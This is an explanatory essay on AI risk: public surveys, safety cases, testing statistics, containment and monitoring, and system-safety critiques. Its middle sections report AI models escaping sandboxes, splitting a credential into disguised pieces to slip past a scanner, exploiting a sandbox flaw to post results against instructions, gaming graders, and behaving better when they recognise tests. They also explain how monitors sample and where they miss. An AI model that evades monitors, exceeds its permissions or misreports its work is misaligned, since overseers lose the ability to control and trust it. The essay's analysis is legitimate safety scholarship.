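Surveys from 2025 suggest that Americans want more caution than they are getting. The Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults in June 2025 how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Fifty-seven per cent rated AI's risks to society as high, while 25 per cent rated its benefits as high.

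Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, asked 3,128 adults that spring to choose between two policies. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI's development, while nine per cent wanted AI developed as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer rules. In the autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 adults about superhuman AI. Sixty-four per cent said that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever.

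The wording of these questions probably made caution more attractive. Gallup asked respondents to give up only speed, and they might have answered differently if the question had mentioned patients waiting for a cure. "Proven safe" is also a standard that cars and vaccines couldn't meet. Still, an 80 to 9 majority is too large for wording alone to explain, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public has tacitly accepted AI risk in exchange for progress.

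None of the three surveys asked people what chance of disaster they would accept. Fox-Glassman and Weber asked how many times safer an activity would have to be before people accepted it. Pollsters could adapt that question for AI, but they would first have to give people an estimate of the current risk. Whether they chose an estimate of 0.38 per cent or 50 per cent would affect the answers more than any other decision they made.

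## What technical safety work can and cannot establish

People can't sensibly accept or refuse a risk without some idea of how large it is, and much of the evidence about AI risk comes from the developers' own safety work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes that work from training to release. The company uses several layers of protection. A model has to pass one safety review before OpenAI's staff can use it for practical work, and another before the public can use it.

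### Training, tests and thresholds

Alignment starts in training, which for frontier models includes *reinforcement learning*. A program called a grader scores each attempt at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for this stage, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, recommend that AI agents and human reviewers look for faulty training tasks and that graders penalise exploits, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Graders also shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, in case training teaches the model to hide its cheating, as it did in Bowen Baker's experiments.

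A new model can be worse aligned than the one before. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report on GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release. The model was less honest with users about what it had done than its predecessor, and it would push ahead with a task without asking for permission. OpenAI's tests caught these problems after its alignment training had failed to prevent them.

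Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what a model could do if someone misused it or it stopped following instructions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the *High* level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the *Critical* level could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have those safeguards in place during development.

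OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, severe, new, "instantaneous or irremediable", and measurable. Requiring measurability is sensible, because a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. But the abilities that matter most to a lasting loss of control are autonomous copying, deliberate underperformance on tests and the undermining of safeguards, and in 2025 OpenAI put these on a separate list for further research because they did not yet meet all the criteria.

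### Containment and monitoring

OpenAI admits that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it depends heavily on containment. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates it from the physical computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of the company's strongest models try to break out. In August OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened these barriers. The barriers still failed in September because of a mistake in the settings of the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

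Monitoring is supposed to catch what containment and alignment miss. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes OpenAI's approach. Small programs called activation probes first look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's reasoning and tool use, and if something looks wrong, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes did not flag.

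Suppose the probes miss one sort of misbehaviour. A single instance then has a 5 per cent chance of reaching the reviewer through random sampling. If the model does the same thing 59 times, the chance that the reviewer sees at least one instance rises to 95 per cent (1 − 0.95^59). Random sampling is therefore much more likely to catch repeated misbehaviour than a single serious act. This may be why OpenAI's frontier training runs go straight to the reviewer.

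The monitor also has to follow whole sequences of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a scanner blocking a model's attempt to use a login credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and joined them later, so the scanner never encountered it whole. Each step could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI hadn't predicted such behaviour from its tests, so it suspended access to the model and built a monitor that reviews everything an agent has done in a session.

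Some evidence suggests that the newer monitoring works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July attack on Hugging Face, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI had already studied that attack, so catching it in a replay doesn't prove much. The September escape is better evidence because nobody knew it was coming. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later.

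IT之家 reports that OpenAI can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That is fast enough to interrupt a break-in that takes a day, but too slow to prevent a secret from leaking in one message. Monitoring also uses an estimated 20 per cent on top of the computing power that the monitored models use, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

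### Safety cases

Each of these layers produces evidence, and a *safety case* is a way to work out what that evidence shows as a whole. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Test results, however extensive, are not a safety case without a reason to think that a model with those results will be safe in that context.

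OpenAI's September guidelines call for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to 卜淑情's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese summary, a member of another team writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. OpenAI calls true safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines don't cover a model's use after training.

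Published sketches show how much such an argument has to carry. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns an AI that developers train through debate, in which AI systems expose the flaws in each other's answers. The sketch depends on four claims:

1. The AI has become good at debate.
2. An AI that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest once it is in use.
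4. People will use it where some errors are tolerable.

If each of the four claims has a 90 per cent chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is only 66 per cent (0.9^4). Because of the fourth claim, the argument applies to an assistant whose mistakes other people can correct, but not to a system that could do irreversible harm with one mistake.

A harder case is *scheming*, in which an AI hides its real aims from its developers. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* that a developer could argue that its model can't scheme, that it can't do serious harm by scheming, or that the safeguards would hold even if it tried. The first two arguments get weaker as models improve. Anthropic started from that problem in its 2024 safety-case sketches, imagining a model so capable that its developers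 can't rule out deliberate underperformance on their tests.

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's guidelines are a great improvement but doubts that following all of them would make a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about safety arguments that consist of a list of known dangers, since the list may be incomplete. He would also count an attempted escape as an incident even if a barrier stopped it.

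### Automated safety research

The most hopeful recent evidence for technical safety work comes from Anthropic. Alignment research is slow because skilled people must devise methods, run experiments and check results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to AI. They chose ten known failures, such as deception, inventing facts, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to read earlier research, propose training methods, try each one on a small open model for about 30 minutes, and share their scores.

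The agents reduced all ten failures. In every case, their top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. But the agents could try roughly 150 methods and keep the best, while the people had to submit their ideas without testing them.

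A further experiment is closer to what developers will need if models become more capable than the people who train them. In it, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released.

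If safety work becomes this cheap, it might keep pace with capabilities. But the agents only made the failures less common and did not eliminate them. In two runs on sycophancy, they closed just 23 and 29 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. They also had a score to improve, and Chen and colleagues point out that no such score exists for a failure that is new or very rare. Some failures may appear only after days of autonomous work, which would make it impossible to test hundreds of remedies in a weekend. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the cheating that the monitor found affected the reported results, but these agents weren't trying very hard to hide it.

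### How many tests are enough

Tests can show that a failure is rare, but they need a great many trials to do it. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians set that chance at 5 per cent:

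(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 1 million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If the model fails once, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

Whether three million trials are practical depends on how long each one takes. They are easy to run if a model can answer the question in seconds. If each trial takes an agent an hour, 1,200 agents working at once would need about 15 weeks. If each trial takes a week, the same agents would need 48 years, and the company would have replaced the model long before they finished.

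People also tend to read too much into a clean record. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help from its test driver, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37 per cent chance of a clean record. At 95 per cent confidence, the record supports only the claim that the car has fewer than three failures per million miles.

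A failure rate of one in a million is good enough for most purposes. If a model carries out 100 million tasks a day, about 100 will go wrong, and the company can repair the damage, for example by restoring deleted files. The same rate would be far too high if a single failure could be irreversible, and no practical number of trials could show that such a failure is rare enough. Since nobody can safely rehearse a loss of control, developers have to test for milder behaviour, such as an attempt to leave a sandbox, and then make a case for how that behaviour relates to a loss of control.

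### When a clean record stops applying

The calculation also assumes that the trials are representative of the conditions in which the model will be used. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which would make the million miles weaker evidence of safety.

Even a small mismatch between a model's tests and its real tasks can make the estimated failure rate far too low. Suppose 1 per cent of the real tasks are unlike anything in the tests. Three million clean trials give no information about those tasks. If the model failed on all of them, its overall failure rate would be 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times the rate the developer thought it had ruled out.

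Attackers deliberately look for the mismatch. OpenAI and its partners had tested ChatGPT's underlying technology for months, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that users got around its safety measures within a day of release. A developer can't use a random sample of ordinary requests to predict how the model will respond to someone who tries 500 requests and keeps the one that works.

Safe behavior by one model doesn't establish that the next one will behave safely either. OpenAI asked its long-running model to improve the training of a small language model and report its results only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses. Public instructions for the task said to post results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked GitHub, but the new one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and posted its results. OpenAI quickly withdrew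 the post, but other people had already seen the method and started to use it. The company saw the episode as further support for iterative deployment.

### Models that recognise tests

AI models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each one was to be a test. Given one test and one real-use example, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for the people in the study.

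A safety test is less reliable if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model's outputs also referred more often to the possibility of a test, and it misbehaved less when they did. Some of the improvement may therefore have been limited to tests. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs mentioned being tested in about 13 per cent of conversations in an automated audit.

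By February 2026, Apollo Research had examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and declined to give a formal assessment. The model talked about being tested so often that Apollo judged the results would provide little evidence about its alignment. Anthropic reported this when it released the model.

The effect on the statistics is easy to work out in the worst case. Suppose a model recognises a proportion *r* of its tests and always behaves well when it does. If *f* is its failure rate when it doesn't recognise a test, then it fails in only (1 − r) × f of the trials. A clean record of *n* trials then shows only that

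f < 3 / (n × (1 − r))

If a model always behaves safely when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90 per cent of its tests, a developer would need 30 million clean trials instead of three million to show a failure rate below one in a million. If it recognises every test, no number of trials is enough. Real models aren't this consistent, and many behave the same way whether or not they notice a test. But a developer would have to know that its own model does so before relying on the three million figure.

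Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set a level at which training must stop, according to The Indian Express. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made recognition more common. Developers can also build tests from records of real work, which makes the tests harder to distinguish from real use. It is still difficult to know whether a model that has stopped mentioning tests has also stopped noticing them.

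### Proving that a system is safe

Dalrymple and colleagues think developers of the most dangerous systems should prove that those systems are safe instead of relying on tests. Bridge engineers made a similar change. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the figure fell below 0.4 per cent once engineers had a better theory of why bridges stand up.

Their proposal, called *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof, or at least a limit on the probability of failure, that other people can check. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had argued for something similar in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), mainly because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.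 A simple program that people understand can check every step of a proof, even one written by an AI that nobody trusts. People could then use an AI far more intelligent than themselves without having to understand how it thinks or believe anything it told them.

If we could prove mathematically that an AI model is safe, that would be the best answer to the limits of testing. A proof covers every case within its assumptions, including rare cases and those an attacker chooses, and it holds whether or not the model recognises a test. Engineers already use such proofs for aircraft controllers and for robots that must avoid collisions.

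The protection a proof offers depends on its specification and its model of the world. In 2009 Australian researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. In 2018 other researchers published Spectre, an attack that steals secrets by measuring small differences in how long a processor takes to complete operations. The seL4 proof was still correct, but its model of the processor left out timing, so it offered no protection against such attacks.

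A correct specification of harm is much harder to write than one for an operating system. For example, a rule might say that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, but whether it is harmful to tell somebody to take aspirin depends on their other medicines, their age and whether they are telling the truth. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a different rule, that the chatbot must never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to tell what the chatbot believes. People also disagree about whether some advice is harmful, such as advice to have an operation that will probably help but might kill the patient. It is easier to specify a narrow property, such as a limit on how poisonous a proposed drug may be.

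A correct world model would have to cover whatever the AI can affect, including people. One option is to require the plan to be safe whatever people do, so that the model doesn't have to predict their behavior. This is rigorous, but it might rule out nearly every useful plan, since almost any plan can go wrong if somebody is determined to misuse it.

Small errors in the world model also compound. If the model has a chance *ε* of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, this minimum is about 90 per cent for 1,000 steps and 37 per cent for 10,000.

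Dalrymple and colleagues have two replies to the complaint that the world is too complicated to model. First, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets people examine them. This is a strong reply, because a developer that relies on tests also assumes that the world will resemble the tests. Second, an AI that could carry out a complicated plan against humanity would need an accurate model of the world, so such a model must be possible. This is less convincing, because a model can be accurate enough for an attacker to carry out one plan without being accurate enough for a verifier to rule out every plan that would work.

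Since 2024, AI has become good at writing proofs, but world models have been harder to build. As early as 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof produced machine-checked solutions to three of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) included guaranteed safety in its research agenda but noted that world models "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents a vision, supported by early results, of world models that an AI can learn and a verifier can analyse. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, October 2026) reviewed 163 works and warned that a world model can predict accurately and still lead to unsafe decisions, because errors can also enter through the AI's memory, planning or actions.

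So far these methods are most promising for parts of a system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests using guarantees for single modules, so that people would have less to monitor. A developer might prove that the software around a sandbox never passes a message to the internet. To prevent a failure like the one in September, the proof would have to cover the network's settings as well as the software's code.

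### Whether control is impossible in principle

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks no amount of technical work will be enough to contain AI risk. His *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) uses the term "AI safety skeptic" for someone who, like him, accepts that AI is dangerous but doubts that anyone can make it safe. He argues in other work, including *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), that people can't control a superintelligence even in principle.

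He argues that people can't predict every decision of a superintelligence, because they would have to be as intelligent as it is. He also argues that nobody can fully verify it, because mathematicians have proved that no method can decide for every possible program whether it will ever behave in a given way. He adds the paradox that an AI ordered to disobey can't obey the order without disobeying it.

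None of these arguments proves as much as he wants. A beginner can't predict a chess program's next move but can be certain that it will be legal, because a simpler part of the software enforces the rules. The theorem about programs rules out a method that works for all of them, but a developer only needs one that works for the program it wants to run, and it can refuse to run any program that the method can't settle. The paradox shows that no system can follow every conceivable order, just as no obedient soldier can, but it doesn't rule out a system that can follow an order to stop.

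Yampolskiy's practical argument is better. He says that a superintelligence might make billions of decisions, so even a tiny error rate would eventually lead to a disaster. That is correct if the chance of disaster is the same for each decision. Barriers can keep the risk from growing with every decision, for example by leaving a system no means of reaching a weapon. But the barriers have to hold against something more intelligent than the people who built them. The replies to Yampolskiy are therefore more convincing for systems with narrow powers than for the general superintelligence he describes.

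OpenAI's leaders now accept part of this. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in late 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. They propose limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which the industry could raise as its safety methods improve. Unlike Yampolskiy, they expect those methods to improve enough to raise the limits.

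The limits would need a reliable measure of capability. OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture the improvement from letting a model reason step by step. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, and outsiders can't check them.

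### What a measurement leaves open

Better measurements and proofs would not settle how much risk to accept. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a "safe enough" system as one that doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, so a developer can't finish a safety case until somebody has decided what is unacceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues require the same decision for guaranteed safe AI, because they define it to include a specification that expresses society's limits on risk. They think those limits should ideally come from collective deliberation.

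A technical framework contains many smaller versions of this decision. When a company chooses how often a model may recognise a test before training must stop, or how many suspicious actions its monitors may miss, it is also choosing how much risk other people will bear. Companies currently make these choices mostly by themselves. Altman and Brockman say that society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence, but InfoCom notes that their proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

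## Causes of AI failures that lie outside the model

An AI company decides how much risk other people will bear, sets its own deadlines, chooses its customers and decides who may stop a launch. Bad decisions about these things can cause an accident even if the model does exactly what its developers intended. Engineers who work in *system safety* treat safety as a property of a whole operation, including its management, and have studied such accidents in aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. Some of them think AI developers are wrong to look for safety in the model rather than in the whole operation.

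### Perrow and Leveson on accidents

In 1979, more than half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote a paper on the accident for the presidential commission, explains in *Accidents, Normal* that four things had failed at once. Three of them had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have dealt with any one of these failures. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading instrument readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

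Perrow thinks such accidents are bound to happen, though rarely, in systems that have both *interactive complexity*, which means that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned, and *tight coupling*, which means that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but not tightly coupled, because somebody else can teach the class if a lecturer falls ill. A dam is tightly coupled, but its failures are easy to understand.

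Testing can't rule out these accidents, because there are too many combinations to try. A plant with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and about 3.9 million groups of four. The 1,200 agents that OpenAI ran in July 2026 could form more than 700,000 pairs.

Extra safeguards may not help, since they add parts that can fail. Engineers had added a piece of zirconium to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature, but in 1966 it broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should abandon, shrink or completely redesign some technologies that could kill hundreds at once.

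In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) call Perrow's view too pessimistic. They agree that backup devices can cause accidents, but point out that engineers can also make a system simpler or loosen the connections between its parts. For example, air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, so one controller's mistake needn't cause a collision.

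The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that accidents are failures of control. Safe operation depends on limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, that people at several levels have to enforce. Legislators set rules for regulators, who set rules for companies, whose managers direct engineers and operators. Each level also needs accurate reports from the one below. An accident happens when a limit is missing or wrong, or when nobody enforces it.

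A system can fail even when none of its components do. Leveson describes a chemical reactor in England whose computer controlled both the catalyst and the cooling water. Its programmers had instructions to make it respond to any fault in the plant by sounding an alarm and leaving the controls as they were. One day the computer received a warning of low oil in a gearbox when the catalyst was already in the reactor and the flow of cooling water had only begun to increase. It sounded the alarm and kept the water at a low flow. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air, although the software and every other component had worked as designed. An engineer can judge a valve's reliability by examining it alone, but Leveson considers it meaningless to call the valve safe without knowing what plant it is in.

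### The crash near Cali

In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The crew were hurrying to start their descent and had asked to approach via a radio beacon called Rozo. Their chart labelled the beacon R, so one of the pilots typed R into the navigation computer. But in the computer, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains.

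Leveson gives seven explanations for the mistake, from the cockpit up to international standards.

| Level | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Crew procedure | The captain entered the beacon without the usual check by the other pilot |
| Pilot | He changed course without checking where the new course led |
| Chart and computer | The chart used R for Rozo, but the computer needed all four letters |
| The computer's designers | The display did not show that the first beacon on its list wasn't the nearest |
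| The airline's training | Pilots got no warning that beacons in South America could share a label |
| The supplier of charts and data | It did not tell airlines that its charts and its computer data differed |
| International standards | No single standard covered electronic navigation data |

If an investigator blamed only the pilot, the next crew would still have the same chart and display, even though the explanation would be logically complete. Leveson reports that investigators attribute 70 to 80 per cent of accidents to operator error. She finds this unsurprising because workers have to bend some rules to do their jobs, so an investigator can nearly always find one that was broken.

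She wants investigators to report the causes at every level, which makes it easier to find remedies that protect more people. A better display would help every airline that used the computer, while better training would help only one. However, her list doesn't show how much each cause contributed, so an airline that can afford only two remedies still needs another way to choose them.

Regulators had a larger part in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new flight-control system. Boeing told regulators that the system's good performance on a military tanker was evidence enough. But the tanker's version compared readings from two sensors, while the 737's relied on one, and Boeing didn't explain the important differences to pilots. The tanker's record was poor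 evidence about the 737 because a component's safety depends on the system it is part of, which is also why Leveson won't call a valve safe by itself.

### How critics apply this to AI

*Unsafe at Any AUC*, by Kroll and colleagues, reviews research on past disasters and looks for the same failings in AI companies. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) It identifies six recurring problems: poor judgement of risk, bad incentives, constant time pressure, hostility to bad news, the belief that safe parts make a safe system, and shifting responsibility onto operators. It concludes that AI developers already show all six, and that no improvement in a model's scores would fix them.

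Silicon Valley Bank is an example of hostility to bad news. Its risk staff found in a test that a rise in interest rates would endanger its bonds, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank collapsed. An AI company could make the same mistake by rewriting an alignment test that its new model had failed.

Responsibility for an AI failure can be pushed onto the operator, as happened after the fatal crash of Uber's self-driving test car in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the car's software had also failed to recognise the victim. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls an operator in this position a *moral crumple zone*, because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision. A nurse whose job is to check a medical chatbot's advice may be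 blamed in the same way if the chatbot recommends a dangerous drug.

This method shares a weakness that Perrow noticed in accident investigations. If investigators find two bad conditions at a plant that exploded, they blame those conditions, but nobody inspects the plants that had both and didn't explode. Plenty of companies rush their work and discourage bad news without causing a disaster. Checking for the six problems is therefore a good way to look for danger, but a company that has them may not be about to have an accident.

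In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Roel Dobbe (2025) of Delft University of Technology criticizes the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by 96 experts published in January 2025. He argues that the report defines safety mainly by a model's outputs and so confuses safety with reliability. A face-recognition system can work perfectly for a government that uses it to persecute people. Flying is safe even though weather forecasts are often wrong, because pilots know how to respond when the weather changes. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, since nobody can say what a model must not do without knowing where people will use it. For dangerous work, he would often prefer a simpler model built for one purpose.

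The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, said in a *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), that only a sociotechnical approach could limit AI's dangers. They called the technical agenda "inadequate" and observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing in technical safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. At a Stanford workshop later that year, Lazar said the best hope was to combine technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power, according to *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024).

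Lazar and Nelson's criticism implies that AI companies need to add to their technical work. Dobbe's is more radical, because it implies that the companies should begin with the setting, such as a hospital or an airport, and consider the model afterwards.

### Use in a setting that the tests did not cover

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, "AI Safety Is Not a Model Property", that a model often lacks the information it would need to avoid doing harm. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot to write an email telling a colleague to open an attachment before an urgent deadline. Honest employees send such emails every day. If the attachment contains malware, the email is part of a crime, but the chatbot never receives the attachment. A developer could train the model to refuse all such requests, but that would make it much less useful in an office. An email filter that inspects attachments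 would be a better defense.

A model can also do harm because its makers chose the wrong thing for it to predict. Kroll and colleagues cite a program that helped decide which American patients should get extra care. It used each patient's medical costs as a measure of how ill they were. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs, and more accurate predictions of cost would not have corrected this.

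Defenders of technical work reply that engineers can write social concerns into a model's requirements, and they are often right. Researchers working with the program's maker removed most of the bias by having it predict patients' health as well as their costs. Valenzuela and Harding describe a project in which Anthropic and a partner organisation asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. A model trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on the company's and was slightly less biased.

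This reply is compatible with system safety, since Dobbe also wants people to decide what must not happen in a particular setting and then set requirements for each part of the system, including the model. But someone outside the model has to notice the harm and decide whose concerns count. The public's list included only rules with broad support, so a rule that mattered a lot to a small group might never have reached the model.

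### Commercial and national competition

Competition can weaken safeguards that everyone agreed to. In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Union Carbide and its Indian subsidiary had removed the plant's refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut the workforce, partly to save money. Leveson argues that no single decision made the plant dangerous, and that if one worker's mistake hadn't set off the disaster, something else would have.

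Suppose managers spend a little less on each of a plant's three independent safeguards, so that each fails five times in 100 instead of once. The chance of all three failing together then rises 125-fold, from one in a million to one in 8,000, even though none of the savings looked reckless.

Governments can create the same pressure without any market. Kroll and colleagues recount that the Soviet leadership demanded faster construction of nuclear plants, which led the industry to ignore design flaws. On the night of the Chernobyl accident, operators delayed a safety test for hours so that nearby factories had enough power to meet their quotas. The late shift then ran the test without recognising the danger. In AI, Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* warns that growing tension with China could add to the risk of human extinction as much as reduce it, because fear of losing a race can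 make people careless.

A safer model might increase this pressure by making companies more willing to remove people from decisions. The AI researcher David Krueger (2023) points out in *Sociotechnical AI safety* that staff may take weeks to discuss a result, but an AI could act on it in milliseconds. A company that spends a week discussing each change can make about 50 changes a year, while a rival that lets an AI decide in an hour could make more than 8,000.

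Competition can also improve safety when failures cost a company money. Kroll and colleagues give the example of *site reliability engineering*, the practice that keeps large websites running. Its main tool is an *error budget*. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9 per cent of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. If the service uses up those minutes, the engineers can delay new features until it is stable. This works because managers agree to the limit before they are under pressure to launch. They can still overrule the engineers, but the practice deliberately makes that difficult. A monthly allowance would be a bad way to handle irreversible harm, but an AI company could similarly agree in advance which test results would stop a launch.

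An error budget is also specific enough to test, since anyone with the records can check whether a company kept to its limit. Critics complain that sociotechnical proposals are too vague to test, and many of the others are. Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, defend the approach but admit that people use the word "sociotechnical" so loosely that it loses its value. Kroll and colleagues concede that hardly anyone has studied whether documenting datasets and models, a popular recommendation, makes AI systems safer.

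When researchers do test an organisational remedy, it may prove weak. Experiments have found that an assigned devil's advocate has little effect if colleagues see the dissent as an exercise. The written dissents that OpenAI's training guidelines require could have the same weakness. The training team's duty to answer them and senior staff's power to veto a run may do more for safety than the dissents.

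### Safety that no company is paid to supply

Krueger mainly argues that protection from extinction is a common good. A company that makes its AI safer pays the whole cost, but everyone on Earth benefits. He imagines a system that could earn him a billion dollars but has a one in a million chance of killing everyone.

If an AI system has a one in a million chance of killing everyone, the expected loss is 8,200 lives, or $82 billion at the American regulators' value of $10 million per life. The system's owner faces the same chance of death, but by the same measure $10 would compensate him. If he thinks only of himself, he'll build the system. Suppose $100 million of research would halve the risk. The research would be worth $41 billion to the world but only $5 to him, so he has no selfish reason to pay for it.

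A careful company may also reduce the overall risk only slightly by acting alone. If ten companies each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so is 9.6 per cent. If one company eliminates its own risk, that chance falls only to 8.6 per cent.

Krueger thinks partial success at alignment could make matters worse, a problem he calls the "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to use a badly aligned system, so it does little harm. A somewhat better aligned system is still not trustworthy, but it is useful enough to sell, so its developer has a huge incentive to release it. The danger falls again only if further work makes the system trustworthy.

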